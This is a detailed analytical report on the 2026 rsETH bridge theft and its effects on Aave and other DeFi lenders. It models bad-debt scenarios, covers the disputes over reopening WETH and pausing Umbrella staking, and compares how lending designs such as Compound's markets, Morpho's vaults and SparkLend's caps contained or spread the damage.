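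| Fall in ether | Debt eligible for liquidation, Ethereum | Bad debt, Ethereum | Bad debt, four L2s combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $53.31 million | $0.17 million | $0.10 million |
| 25% | $147.04 million | $1.00 million | $0.45 million |
| 30% | $217.47 million | $2.86 million | $1.15 million |
| 40% | $604.77 million | $24.26 million | $3.82 million |
| 50% | $940.06 million | $100.82 million | $10.39 million |

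These losses would add to any bad debt from rsETH and fall mainly on stablecoin depositors. The figures appear to assume that nobody liquidates any loans until ether reaches the stated price. Otherwise, liquidators would close most of the loans earlier, while the collateral still covered them.

In the example above, the $8,050 loan starts to produce bad debt once ether has fallen 15.5%:

*1 − (8,050 × 1.05 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 15.5%*

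If nobody has acted by the time ether is down 20%, the collateral is worth $8,000. Liquidators will repay $7,619 of the debt in exchange for it, leaving $431 as bad debt.

This helps explain a warning from monetsupply.eth on 20 April that a fall of 15% to 20% could cause a large build-up of bad debt. That range was right for users who had borrowed the maximum, but few had. Aave estimated that a 20% fall would create less than $0.3 million of bad debt across all five markets. A serious loss required a fall of around 40% or more while liquidators were unable or unwilling to act.

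Among the L2s, the first loans would have become eligible for liquidation after a fall of just 0.77% on Base and 1.77% on Arbitrum. Mantle's borrowers had been much more careful, and their first loans would have become eligible only after a fall of 22%.

### The dispute over reopening WETH

On 21 April, Aave reopened the WETH reserve on Core. The Defiant reported that Prime, a separate Aave market on Ethereum, was still frozen, but Aave announced transactions that unfroze both. Users could again deposit WETH and borrow it against collateral other than rsETH. The loan-to-value limit for WETH stayed at zero, so depositors still could not borrow stablecoins against it.

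Some users objected that reopening would let more depositors leave before Aave assigned any loss. Withdrawals had been allowed all along, but reopening meant that new depositors could supply the ether for others to withdraw. One user wanted Aave to stop WETH withdrawals entirely until it had a solution. That would have prevented fast depositors from leaving the loss to slower ones, but it would also have locked in all WETH depositors, including people who needed their money and had never used rsETH.

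MEXC's *Aave's WETH unfreeze hands leverage to whales and illiquidity to everyone else* (2026) reports a different objection from Monetsupply.eth. He pointed out that weETH was trading about 0.5% below its value in ether, while the cost of borrowing WETH on Core was capped at about 5.15% a year with compounding. A looper could borrow WETH, buy the discounted weETH and wait for its price to recover, a trade he estimated would return close to 45% a year. Any new WETH in the reserve might therefore go to loopers instead of depositors waiting to withdraw.

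The 45% depends on how quickly the discount closes. At an illustrative ten times leverage, recovering 0.5% is worth 5% of the looper's own money. Holding the position costs about 20% a year, because the interest on nine parts of debt exceeds the 2.64% yield on ten parts of weETH:

*9 × 5.15% − 10 × 2.64% ≈ 20%*

If the discount closes in four weeks, the looper makes about 3.5%, or roughly 45% at an annual rate. If it takes three months, interest uses up the whole gain. The discount could also widen, so The Defiant's phrase "near-risk-free" understates the risk, but the criticism of Aave still has merit. At the old rate of 8.35%, loopers would have profited only if the discount closed within about five weeks, so the rate cut made it easier for them to compete with waiting depositors.

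L2 users were also angry that Aave had reopened WETH only on Ethereum, which some took as a sign that it intended to leave them with the losses. The four L2 reserves stayed frozen until May. LlamaRisk explained in *WETH Unfreeze and LTV Restoration Across Aave V3 Instances* (2026) that the repair had progressed far enough to make the restrictions unnecessary.

### The rsETH pause

By 24 April, Aave had also paused rsETH on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Mantle and Linea, according to AMBCrypto's *DeFi protocols move to restore rsETH backing as Aave pauses markets*. Unlike the earlier freeze, the pause blocked withdrawals of rsETH as well as deposits and loans, according to CryptoRank's *Aave pauses rsETH reserves to maximize fund recovery*. Even depositors who had borrowed nothing could no longer withdraw their rsETH. The pause was meant to contain the risk while recovery work continued.

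### When depositors could withdraw again

There was no single day on which withdrawals resumed. The pools became usable again only when repayments exceeded withdrawals for some time.

Stablecoin liquidity began to recover after 22 April. Datum Labs figures in *KelpDAO Postmortem* show that borrowers repaid $442.3 million of USDT over the following days, but depositors withdrew $336.4 million, so only $105.9 million became available. USDC repayments of $184.6 million left $108.8 million available. New deposits contributed little to the recovery.

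WETH took longer. Utilisation on Core was 87.7% on 18 May, a month after the theft, so about an eighth of deposits could be withdrawn. Utilisation was even lower in the reserves on Arbitrum, Base and Linea.

Depositors on Mantle waited longest. In late May, deposits in the reserve there still totaled 39,883 WETH. By 4 June, depositors had withdrawn about 25,000 of it, according to LlamaRisk, and 1,933 WETH was unborrowed. The higher borrowing rate had been restored just over two weeks earlier, but rsETH redemptions had also reopened, so it is hard to say how much the rate contributed.

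On 1 July, *Aave Rebuilds Function After Kelp Shock, but Not Its Old Depth* (2026) put WETH utilisation on Ethereum at 80.6%, with about $620 million available. USDT utilisation was 75.4%, while USDC utilisation was still 90.2%, which left about $200 million for depositors to withdraw.

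## How large the bad debt could have been, and who would have paid

Depositors who could not withdraw their WETH in April also did not know how much of it they would eventually get back. That depended on who would bear the loss of the tokens missing from the lockbox, and Kelp had not yet decided. Aave's incident report of 20 April estimated $123.7 million of bad debt if Kelp spread the loss over all rsETH holders, and $230.1 million if only holders on L2s bore it. Neither happened, because a coalition later restored rsETH's backing.

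### From missing tokens to bad debt

On 20 April, there were 152,577 copies of rsETH on other networks, and the lockbox held 40,373 tokens to back them:

*152,577 − 40,373 = 112,204 rsETH without backing*

The lockbox had held only 116,723 tokens before the theft. The number of copies had probably grown because the attacker sent about 36,000 of the stolen tokens to Arbitrum, where the bridge minted new copies.

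In the shared-loss scenario, every rsETH token on every network loses the same percentage. Kelp had enough ether to back 629,689 tokens, so adding the 112,204 without backing gives 741,893 claims:

*loss per token = 112,204 ÷ 741,893 ≈ 15.12%*

In the L2-only scenario, rsETH on Ethereum keeps its full value, and holders of the copies share what is in the lockbox:

*loss per L2 token = 1 − (40,373 ÷ 152,577) ≈ 73.54%*

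Aave's contractors applied these losses to 119 positions with rsETH collateral. They recalculated each health factor, assumed that liquidators would act at the new price, and added up the debt that remained. These are the results for the main WETH reserves:

| WETH reserve | Shared loss: bad debt | Share of deposits | L2-only loss: bad debt | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 39,571 WETH | 1.54% | 0 | 0% |
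| Mantle | 4,480 WETH | 9.54% | 33,542 WETH | 71.45% |
| Arbitrum | 4,454 WETH | 3.11% | 38,232 WETH | 26.67% |
| Base | 2,643 WETH | 3.00% | 20,529 WETH | 23.28% |
| Ink | 744 WETH | 2.23% | 6,018 WETH | 18.00% |
| Linea | 34 WETH | 0.24% | 382 WETH | 2.68% |
| **All assets** | **$123.7 million** | | **$230.1 million** | |

The dollar totals include small losses in other reserves, mainly wstETH.

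Core would have had about three quarters of the bad debt in the shared-loss scenario, but its WETH reserve was so large that depositors would have lost only 1.54%. Mantle would have fared worst in both scenarios. At a typical E-Mode loan-to-value ratio of 93%, a 73.54% fall in the collateral's value turns about 72% of a loan into bad debt. Mantle's 71.45% shortfall therefore implies that nearly all the WETH there had been lent against wrsETH.

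### The attacker's largest loan after a 15.12% loss

The attacker's largest position, on Core, shows how a loss on rsETH would have become a loss for WETH depositors:

| | Before | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | $131.07 million | $111.25 million |
| Debt | $121.29 million | $121.29 million |
| Loan-to-value | 92.5% | 109.0% |
| Health factor | 1.03 | 0.87 |

Liquidators would have taken all of the collateral. With a 1% bonus, they would have repaid slightly less than it was worth:

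*bad debt = $121.29 million − ($111.25 million ÷ 1.01) ≈ $11.1 million*

The rsETH would have lost $19.8 million in value, but WETH depositors would have lost only $11.1 million. The collateral was originally worth $9.8 million more than the debt, and that excess, minus the liquidators' bonus, would have covered the rest of the loss.

This margin would have made little difference to loans on L2s in the L2-only scenario. The attacker's largest loan on Arbitrum was $28.56 million against $31.01 million of rsETH. After a loss of 73.54%, the collateral would have been worth $8.2 million, leaving about $20.4 million of bad debt.

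### Why sharing the loss reduces bad debt

The same number of tokens is missing in both scenarios, yet the L2-only scenario produces almost twice as much bad debt. Aave's report attributes the difference to the margin on each loan, which absorbs losses before the lender does.

Suppose two borrowers each have rsETH worth 100 ether and owe 92 WETH, and their collateral loses 30 ether in total. Leaving out the liquidation bonus:

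| | Both share the loss | One borrower bears it all |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral after the loss | 85 and 85 | 70 and 100 |
| Bad debt | 7 + 7 = 14 | 22 + 0 = 22 |

If the two borrowers share the loss, each one's margin of 8 ether absorbs part of it. If one borrower bears the whole loss, the other keeps its margin of 8 ether, and the lender loses 8 ether more than if they had shared it.

Sharing the loss would also have put part of it on rsETH holders who had not borrowed against their tokens. At Aave's price, the 112,204 missing tokens were worth about $277 million. The estimated bad debt is 45% of that in the shared-loss scenario and 83% in the L2-only scenario. A shared loss would therefore have cost WETH depositors less as a group, but Core depositors would have taken on part of the loss that L2 depositors avoided.

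Most of the bad debt in both estimates would have come from borrowers other than the attacker. By the same formula, the attacker's eight loans account for about $17 million of the $123.7 million and $48 million of the $230.1 million. On Core, the EarnETH vault's loan of 111,100 WETH would have left about 9,300 WETH of bad debt after a 15.12% loss, almost twice as much as the attacker's largest loan would have left.

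Bad debt could have exceeded both figures. The calculations assume that liquidators would pay nearly the full remaining value of the rsETH, although exchanges could absorb only a tiny fraction of what liquidators would have to sell. If liquidators had demanded the 19.21% discount at which rsETH traded by 22 April, bad debt on the attacker's largest loan would have been about $16.4 million instead of $11.1 million. Liquidators willing to wait for Kelp to reopen redemptions might have paid more.

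### Why the first estimates differed

Published figures from the first days range from $177 million to $236 million, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $177 million to $196 million | Early estimates of bad debt on Aave |
| $193 million | The attacker's debt on Aave on 20 April |
| About $200 million | Stolen rsETH used as collateral on Aave, early count |
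| $221 million | The same collateral on 20 April, at the full rsETH price |
| $236 million | The attacker's borrowing on Aave, Compound and Euler |

The first range comes from *Aave's Value Plummets Following Exploit* (Miller, 2026), published the day after the theft. Its upper end matches the Blockworks Research figure, which in effect valued the stolen rsETH at zero. It is unclear how the lower end was calculated. The $200 million figure came from PeckShield, a blockchain security company quoted in Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026).

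Counting the attacker's debt as bad debt overstated the loss on those loans, because the rsETH still had some backing. But it left out other loans backed by rsETH. Aave's shared-loss estimate was lower than $193 million because the collateral would have kept about 85% of its value. The L2-only estimate was higher because many other loans on L2s would have become bad debt.

### The estimates fall after Arbitrum freezes ether

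On 21 April, Arbitrum's Security Council, which can take emergency action on that network, froze 30,766 ether at one of the attacker's addresses. Aave then recalculated both scenarios, assuming this ether would go toward backing rsETH. At the normal exchange rate, it could back about 28,800 tokens, roughly a quarter of the shortfall. The losses per token below are based on that number.

| | 20 April | 21 April |
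|---|---|---|
| Shared loss: loss per token | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| Shared loss: total bad debt | $123.7 million | $62.4 million |
| Shared loss: Core WETH shortfall | 1.54% | 0.75% |
| L2-only loss: loss per L2 token | 73.5% | 54.7% |
| L2-only loss: total bad debt | $230.1 million | $162.5 million |
| L2-only loss: Mantle WETH shortfall | 71.45% | 51.47% |
| L2-only loss: Arbitrum WETH shortfall | 26.67% | 18.26% |

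Recovering a quarter of the missing tokens roughly halved the bad debt in the shared-loss scenario. On a loan like the attacker's largest, the borrower's margin covers roughly the first 6.5% of any loss. The loss reaching depositors would therefore have fallen from about 8.6% of the collateral's original value to 4.7%.

Several forum members doubted that Arbitrum would share the money with other networks, since its own token holders would have to approve any release. The frozen ether nearly matched the roughly 30,800 ether the attacker owed on Arbitrum. If all of it had gone to WETH depositors there, their loss in the original L2-only scenario would have fallen from 26.67% to about 5%, while Mantle's depositors would still have lost 71.45%.

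Another user suggested repaying the attacker's Arbitrum loans with the ether and destroying the 36,167 rsETH that secured them. That would have reduced the shared loss to 10.77% per token, according to the user's calculation. It would also have raised the backing of the remaining L2 copies to 34.68%, helping holders in either scenario.

### Should L2 holders have borne the loss alone?

Users of Aave's forum argued at length about which scenario was fair. Their positions did not simply follow their financial interests, as at least one person who argued for equal treatment said they held no rsETH on any network.

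People who wanted to protect rsETH on Ethereum argued that L2 users had accepted the bridge's risks in exchange for lower fees. One commenter in the discussion of Aave's report added that Kelp's terms disclaimed losses from hacks and bridges, and that L2 holders redeemed their tokens through a separate contract. On this view, the L2 tokens were claims on the lockbox that the attacker had robbed.

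The opposing argument relied on the token standard Kelp had chosen, LayerZero's "omnichain fungible token", which treats the tokens on all networks as a single supply. The forum reader who had cited holders' equal redemption rights in reply to Aave argued that favouring holders on Ethereum would break Kelp's own terms and the EU's crypto rules, but added that they were not a lawyer. Another user compared rsETH to a commodity fund whose vault has been robbed, where every share loses value whichever broker holds it.

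The fund comparison assumes that everyone's assets were in the same vault, which was the point in dispute. The separate contract doesn't resolve the dispute either, because it describes how holders redeem their tokens and doesn't establish who agreed to bear losses from a theft. If Kelp's terms didn't cover such losses, both sides were proposing a rule that the terms lacked.

The claim that the L2-only scenario left the loss where it had occurred is also questionable. On Core, the attacker had deposited 53,400 rsETH taken from the lockbox. If Kelp had honoured those tokens in full on Ethereum and left the L2 copies underbacked, Core's WETH depositors would have been repaid from collateral that L2 holders had lost.

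Some objected on practical grounds that sharing the loss would have caused bad debt on Core, which would otherwise have had none. Supporters of sharing replied that the loss there would be small. One WETH depositor preferred sharing because spreading the damage over such a large reserve would make it almost invisible. That is a good reason to prefer the smaller total loss, but it doesn't by itself show that Core depositors owed L2 holders anything.

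### WETH depositors who had never held rsETH

In both scenarios, people who had only lent ether could have lost money. In the L2-only scenario, someone holding rsETH on Ethereum would have lost nothing, while a WETH depositor on Mantle who had never owned rsETH would have lost 71.45%. If the loss had been shared, the rsETH holder would have lost 15.12% and the Mantle depositor 9.54%.

One commenter on Aave's report had deposited ether on Linea for a yield of about 1% a year. The L2-only scenario would have cost Linea depositors 2.68%, more than two and a half years of interest at that rate. The commenter objected to paying for a 93% borrowing limit that Aave's voters had chosen.

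Another user replied that WETH depositors had taken the risk when they supplied a pool that lent against rsETH. Depositors in a shared reserve do bear that risk, but the list of accepted collateral could change after they had deposited. Aave's Core market began lending WETH against rsETH only in early 2026, so anyone who had deposited earlier would have had to follow Aave's votes to notice.

A commenter replying to Aave proposed instead that everyone who had not chosen to hold rsETH should get all their money back, including WETH depositors on every network and people who had staked in Umbrella. This would have required money from another source, because the shortfall was larger than the rsETH borrowers' margins could absorb.

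### How Umbrella would have covered Core

Umbrella pays depositors extra interest for staking their aTokens. In return, Aave's contracts may slash (destroy) part of the stake to cover bad debt. WETH stakers cover only the WETH reserve, and stablecoin stakers cover only their own stablecoin, so Umbrella could not have covered the 1,075 wstETH of bad debt that the shared-loss scenario would have left in Core's wstETH reserve. It also could not have covered any of the losses on L2s, because it operates only on Core.

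The rules are in a guide that LlamaRisk (2025) published four months before the theft. The DAO pays for the first part of any deficit, up to an amount called the deficit offset. In a simplified form, the stakers' loss is:

*slashing = recorded deficit − deficit offset*, if the result is above zero

The guide gives an example with GHO, Aave's own stablecoin, and an offset of 100,000 GHO. Stakers lose nothing if the deficit is 80,000 GHO, and lose 50,000 GHO if it is 150,000 GHO. The offset for WETH was 77 WETH, according to forum members in *[Direct-to-AIP] Pause stkwaWETH Umbrella Staked Token on Ethereum V3* (2026), which was far too small to matter in April.

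On 20 April, stakers had 23,507 WETH in Umbrella, worth about $54 million. They could withdraw only after a 20-day cooldown, during which they still earned rewards and could still lose their stake. If they didn't withdraw within the next two days, they had to start the cooldown again. Stakers had already begun the cooldown for 18,922 WETH, or 80% of the total.

The table shows what would have happened on Core if Kelp had shared the loss while everyone was still in Umbrella, or after the stakers in cooldown had left:

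| Core WETH bad debt | All 23,507 WETH still staked | Only 4,585 WETH still staked |
|---|---|---|
| 39,571 WETH (20 April estimate) | Stakers lose everything; 15,986 WETH uncovered | Stakers lose everything; 34,909 WETH uncovered |
| 19,305 WETH (21 April estimate) | Stakers lose 82%; nothing uncovered | Stakers lose everything; 14,642 WETH uncovered |

Umbrella would have reduced ordinary depositors' loss from 1.54% to about 0.6% under the original estimate, or to zero under the revised one. But its stakers would have lost most or all of their money covering the difference.

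Some had not expected such losses. A staker in *rsETH incident* recalled that Aave's documentation had cited deficits of only $400 on $9.5 billion of loans in an earlier month. The cover had shrunk before the attack. LlamaRisk's guide put it at 35,160 WETH in December, and by 20 April it was about a third smaller. Because of the cooldown, nobody who asked to withdraw after the theft could have done so by then.

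### Did Umbrella cover this kind of loss?

Several stakers argued that they should not have to cover the loss. One wrote in *Pause stkwaWETH Umbrella Staked Token* that WETH itself had worked perfectly, so WETH stakers should not pay for a failure of rsETH. Another said that stakers on Ethereum had never agreed to insure a bridge.

LlamaRisk's guide contradicts the first argument. It says deficits can result from failed liquidations, pricing errors or broken contracts, and describes a case where the collateral fails while the borrowed asset remains sound. Coverage depended on whether the WETH reserve on Core had recorded a deficit. Stakers were right that they did not cover deficits on L2s, but a shared loss would have caused a deficit on Core.

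Aave still had no recorded deficit in April because its oracle kept quoting the old price. The guide had described a nearly identical situation, in which USDe, a dollar token used as collateral, loses some of its backing while Aave's oracle continues to value it at a dollar. In that example, Aave records no deficit until the DAO switches to an oracle that reflects the loss.

Slashing was therefore automatic only after Kelp or Aave updated the price. If they did so before the cooldowns ended, stakers would pay, including those who had asked to leave. Otherwise, those leaving could withdraw in full, and the remaining stakers and ordinary depositors would bear more of the loss. Anyone who began the cooldown on the day of the theft could leave on 8 May.

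### The dispute over pausing Umbrella

Aave's contractors proposed pausing the WETH stakes until Kelp had decided. A pause would block deposits, withdrawals, transfers and slashing, but stakers would still earn rewards. The DAO would have to decide on any later use of the stakers' money.

Cooldowns would keep running during the pause. A staker whose two-day withdrawal window passed while withdrawals were blocked would have to begin another 20-day cooldown. According to the incident report, a pause of more than 22 days would therefore cancel every existing withdrawal request and make the full stake available to cover losses again.

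Supporters gave two conflicting reasons for the pause. According to the incident report and the proposal, it was meant to stop stakers from leaving before the DAO knew whether it needed their money. After stakers objected, a contributor known as kberg emphasised the danger that if Kelp suddenly lowered the rsETH rate, anyone could trigger slashing at once, even if outside money might later cover the loss. One staker pointed out that the pause was first explained as a way to keep stakers' money available to the DAO, and then as a way to protect it.

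The second explanation persuaded some stakers. One called the situation a catch-22. Leaving Umbrella running preserved their right to withdraw, but they could then lose everything before anyone had asked Kelp or LayerZero to contribute.

Opponents replied that stakers had agreed to 20 more days of risk after asking to leave, and that Aave was extending that period because it had become inconvenient. Some stakers might have started their cooldown before the theft. The objection was especially strong because Umbrella was meant to remove this kind of discretion. The proposal to launch it, *[ARFC] Aave Umbrella*, criticised the previous system for "very subjective" slashing rules, under which token holders voted on every case.

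LlamaRisk's guide reserves the DAO's right to modify, pause or end coverage, so the pause itself did not break the published rules. But a right to pause for a few days is different from using a pause to cancel every withdrawal request. A promise to let stakers leave on their original dates would have met the main objection while still preventing premature slashing. Stakers suggested pausing only when a change in the rsETH price was imminent, and using any later recoveries to repay Umbrella first. Neither the proposal nor kberg's explanation included these protections.

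### What happened to the stakers

The pause required a vote by AAVE holders, although Umbrella's original design had let the Protocol Guardian impose one immediately. Around 25 April, a participant in the proposal's discussion pointed out that the pause had not taken effect and argued that the growing rescue effort had made it unnecessary.

LlamaRisk later wrote in *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* that the WETH stakes "had to be paused" and that this had taken a full governance vote. This indicates that AAVE holders approved the pause and that it took effect, but LlamaRisk does not give the vote's result or date, so it is unclear how long the pause delayed any withdrawals. The firm proposed giving the Guardian the power to pause stakes, as the original design had intended, so that a future pause would not have to wait for a vote.

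No staker lost money to slashing because of rsETH. The plan to liquidate the attacker's loans avoided slashing, as Aave had said it would before the vote. After the liquidation on 6 May, *Aave Liquidates Kelp Hacker Positions as Arbitrum Vote Clears Path* reported that Umbrella was untouched, and Anode also recorded that stakers were unaffected.

The episode may still have made the cover more expensive. One forum member had warned that stakers would demand higher rewards if Aave slashed them, and that WETH depositors would demand higher interest if it didn't use Umbrella. In June, TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] Umbrella Parameter Update*, proposed higher rewards for WETH stakers and slightly lower ones for USDC and USDT stakers. It said the increase was needed because the WETH market had historically attracted too little cover. But LlamaRisk's December figure was about 40% above the target,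 so the April dispute may have contributed to the need for higher rewards.

### What the treasury could have paid

Apart from Umbrella, the main reserve against losses was the DAO's treasury, which held $181 million on 20 April. This included $62 million in ether and related tokens, $54 million in AAVE and $52 million in stablecoins.

The treasury's total was larger than the shared-loss estimate of $123.7 million but smaller than the L2-only estimate of $230.1 million. Its AAVE tokens would have been hard to use, since selling a large amount would have pushed down a price that had already fallen sharply. Without them, the treasury had about $127 million, so the DAO could barely have covered a shared loss without Umbrella, and would have had almost nothing left except its own token.

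If Umbrella had paid first, about $38 million of WETH bad debt would have remained on Core. A long-time AAVE holder argued on the forum that this was less than six months of revenue and that the DAO should pay it to protect depositors. The burden was heavier relative to net income. Aave reported revenue of $145 million for 2025 and only $38 million for 2026 up to 20 April, with net income of $16 million in the 2026 period. At that pace, covering the remaining bad debt would have taken about eight and a half months of net income, and covering the whole L2-only loss would have taken more than four years.

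The DAO was not obliged to pay. LlamaRisk's guide excludes the treasury from Umbrella's cover, apart from the small offset, so AAVE holders would have had to approve any spending. Some users wanted the holders to go further, and one suggested issuing about 10% more AAVE and selling it at a small discount to the operators of the affected networks and other interested buyers. That would have shifted part of the loss from WETH depositors to the token holders whose votes had approved rsETH as collateral.

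The DAO began to save money. TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] Pause AAVE Buybacks*, reported that it had stopped buying AAVE on the market on 19 April because the purchases would leave less revenue for a joint rescue.

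## How far the shock spread to other lending platforms and tokens

Most of the attacker's loans came from Aave, but about $39 million came from Compound and less than $1 million from Euler, according to PeckShield figures cited by Glassnode. Morpho had about $1 million of exposure to rsETH, and SparkLend had none. Comparing the five lenders helps separate the effects of a platform's design from those of the collateral it accepted.

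| Lender | Who shares a loss | Link to rsETH on 18 April | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave V3 | Everyone who deposited the same token in the same market | $193 million lent to the attacker | WETH, USDT and USDC run out |
| Compound | Everyone in one market, which lends one token against many kinds of collateral | About $39 million lent to the attacker | Compound pauses its three affected markets on Ethereum |
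| Euler | Everyone in one vault, which lends against selected collateral | Under $1 million lent to the attacker | Euler pauses new rsETH loans |
| Morpho | Everyone in one market, which lends one token against one kind of collateral | About $1 million of exposure in two markets | Heavy withdrawals |
| SparkLend | Same as Aave | None | TVL grows by $1.4 billion in four days |

### Compound's separate markets closed together

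Each market in Compound's third version lends a single token, according to OpenZeppelin's audit of the code (2022). A loss in the WETH market therefore cannot reach people who lend USDC in another market. But Compound accepted rsETH in three of its Ethereum markets (called Comets), which lend USDC, wstETH and WETH, according to *Supply cap Recommendations for rsETH on USDC,wstETH, and WETH Comets on Mainnet* (2026) by Gauntlet, which advises Compound on risk. Lenders in all three were directly exposed.

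According to *Deep Dive* (SanSights, 2026), the attacker supplied rsETH to Compound in batches and borrowed ether and wstETH within about 15 minutes. Compound, like Aave, valued rsETH at Kelp's exchange rate, so these loans also avoided automatic liquidation. *Deep Dive* instead attributes this to a stable market price for rsETH, but that price fell by as much as 19%.

By 19:07 UTC, Compound had paused all three markets, including withdrawals. KPK's *rsETH Exploit* (2026) describes how this affected Balancer, a decentralised exchange for which KPK manages money. Balancer held no rsETH but had deposits on Compound. KPK received an alert about the theft at 18:54, but Compound blocked withdrawals before KPK could act. On 27 April, KPK reported that it had withdrawn Balancer's USDC without loss after the USDC market reopened.

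This lockout differed from Aave's because Compound chose to impose it. The pause stopped lenders who withdrew quickly from leaving any loss to those who were slower, and KPK wrote that it had protected Balancer's deposits. But the pause also locked in USDC lenders, who might have had to wait about as long as stablecoin depositors on Aave.

Compound's voters then cut the deposit caps for rsETH to zero. Compound's *Supply cap Recommendations for rsETH on L2 WETH Comets* (2026), which covered the L2 markets, took effect on 25 April, a week after the theft, and new borrowing in the affected markets could resume only after that. Compound's *Update rsETH Price Feeds on WETH and wstETH Markets (Mainnet)* (2026) also let a small group of signers set upper and lower bounds on the quoted rsETH price, or replace it with a fixed price, without a vote. Compound kept liquidations of rsETH collateral paused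 until that change. According to SanSights, Compound's advisers expected its direct losses to be limited in most plausible scenarios.

Separate lending markets can still close together when one risk affects all of them, and this had happened at Compound before. *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* (Omelchenko) reports that Compound paused withdrawals from three stablecoin markets in November 2025 after Gauntlet warned about deUSD, a dollar token from Elixir. Two of the markets reopened a day later.

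### Why Morpho and Euler had so little exposure

Many Morpho users lend through vaults, which spread their money over several isolated markets chosen by a manager called a curator. Galaxy Research reports that Morpho's chief executive, Paul Frambot, put exposure to rsETH at $1 million across two isolated markets. Glassnode describes the same sum as losses in two of roughly 500 vaults. "Exposure" is more accurate, because in April nobody yet knew how much of that money lenders would lose.

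Isolation kept these loans from endangering lenders in other Morpho markets. The amount was only $1 million because of how much curators and lenders had chosen to lend against rsETH, not because of isolation. They had taken more risk elsewhere. When hackers attacked Resolv, the issuer of the stablecoin USR, in March 2026, 15 of about 500 Morpho vaults had significant exposure, according to ThreatCluster's *Resolv Hack Affects 15 Morpho Vaults, Co-Founder Reports*.

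Each lending vault on Euler has its own list of accepted collateral. DeFiprime's *The KelpDAO rsETH Exploit* reports that Euler paused new rsETH borrowing after the attacker had opened the first loans. The attacker borrowed little on Euler, but that may be because the vaults were small, limits were low, or time ran out, so it is weak evidence that separate collateral lists contained the damage.

Morpho's exposure was small, but it had the largest outflows of any lender except Aave, according to Capozzalo's *SparkLend Sees Over $1B in Deposits Since Kelp Exploit*. KPK manages the endowment of ENS, a service that registers readable names for Ethereum addresses. On the evening of the theft, KPK withdrew the endowment's money from a Morpho ether vault because the vault accepted rsETH as collateral. The endowment itself held no rsETH.

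Vaults bring back part of the problem that isolated markets are meant to solve. A vault depositor shares the losses of every market the curator chose, and withdrawing is quicker than finding out how much of the vault is at risk.

### SparkLend avoided rsETH with the same design as Aave

SparkLend pools deposits as Aave does, so a bad rsETH loan there would also have hurt everyone who lent ether. It avoided this by dropping rsETH as collateral in late January 2026. In a post quoted by Index.vn, Spark's monetsupply.eth called this a safety measure but also described rsETH as one of several "low-usage assets". This suggests that Spark gave up little business, although Index.vn reports that loopers then began moving to Aave, where borrowing ether was cheaper. The decision was prudent, but it does not show that Spark knew about the weakness in Kelp's bridge.

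SparkLend had also accepted rsETH, but on much stricter terms than Aave. MakerDAO's *SparkLend Ethereum* (2025), the vote on the listing, kept rsETH out of E-Mode. It also made the deposit cap rise in steps, with room for at most 2,000 more rsETH each time and 12 hours between increases. Galaxy Research puts SparkLend's loan-to-value limit for rsETH at 72%.

If SparkLend had still accepted rsETH on those terms, the attacker could have deposited about 2,000 tokens immediately and perhaps another 2,000 if an increase was due. At normal value, that would have supported loans of about 3,100 ether:

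*4,000 × 1.07 × 72% ≈ 3,100*

The attacker borrowed 82,650 WETH on Aave. A slowly rising cap could therefore have prevented most of the damage without isolated markets and before anyone noticed the theft. (Galaxy Research and DeFiprime both list SparkLend among the platforms that froze rsETH after the attack. This is hard to reconcile with its removal in January, unless SparkLend was restricting leftover positions.)

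Capozzalo reports that SparkLend's TVL rose from $1.89 billion to $3.3 billion by 22 April, while outstanding loans grew by about $500 million. If TVL excludes money out on loan, as it normally does for lenders, deposits rose by about $1.9 billion. Some of that increase came from Aave. Lido, for example, moved part of its EarnETH vault's wstETH collateral to Spark. But Aave's TVL fell by about $10 billion in the same period, about seven times SparkLend's gain.

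### Losses and lockouts that came through Aave

The EarnETH vault's large rsETH position could have cost it up to about 9,000 ether. Its actual loss of 143.98 ether came from other leveraged positions, in assets such as weETH and wstETH, where borrowing on Aave had come to cost more than the collateral earned. Lido's team had at first expected these positions to lose 400 to 600 ether. In its review, the team concluded that the vault's risk model covered rsETH but not the effect of trouble at Aave on other positions.

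Lido also closed the vault to deposits and withdrawals for 27 days, so even people who had deposited only ether couldn't access it. Until Kelp decided who would bear the loss, nobody could calculate what a share of the vault was worth, and paying some users at the old value would have shifted risk to the rest.

Other yield products depended on Aave in similar ways. *DeFi Yield Aggregators* (Kitzler, Zarinehbaf Asadi and colleagues, 2026) traced a staked-ether vault run by CIAN, the service that had filled Aave's first rsETH caps. In the year to May 2025, users deposited $54.0 million, and CIAN invested 99.7% of it, using flash loans to build leveraged positions on Aave. The study shows how depositors in a staking product can depend on Aave's borrowing rates without opening an account there, but it does not cover April 2026, so it cannot show what this vault lost.

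The Mantle network said in a statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, that the attacker had never used its contracts or markets, but that parts of its ecosystem were also short of liquidity. Other users had borrowed nearly all the WETH in Aave's reserve on Mantle against wrsETH.

Many other services stopped activity as a precaution. Galaxy Research reports that Pendle, which lets users trade a token's future yield separately from its principal, paused its rsETH markets. Yearn, Beefy and Upshift froze vaults that used rsETH. Ethena and Lombard paused LayerZero bridges for their own tokens, which shows that sharing bridge technology was enough to cause disruption.

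### Would isolated markets have contained the damage?

A commenter in *rsETH incident* took Morpho's near-zero exposure as clear proof that isolated markets protect lenders. *Axient* (2026), a design for lending to traders in event markets, makes this idea precise. It defines two pools as strictly isolated if they share no cash, reserves, collateral accounts, guarantees, debts or withdrawal queue, and if neither can change the other's records. A recognised loss in one pool then cannot reduce the other's net assets, because only the first pool's assets can be used to cover it.

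The paper adds that isolated pools can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same stablecoin, price oracle, blockchain or market maker. In April, Compound's three markets all depended on rsETH.

Aave's figures give an idea of how isolation would have changed the losses. On 20 April, Galaxy Research counted 27 positions on Aave V3 Core with WETH loans against rsETH, totalling about $1.16 billion. That was about 502,000 WETH, or a fifth of the reserve. Suppose a separate market, with no idle WETH, had funded all of these loans. In Aave's shared-loss scenario, which never came about, the 39,571 WETH of bad debt on Core would have cost lenders in that market 7.9%:

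*39,571 ÷ 502,000 ≈ 7.9%*

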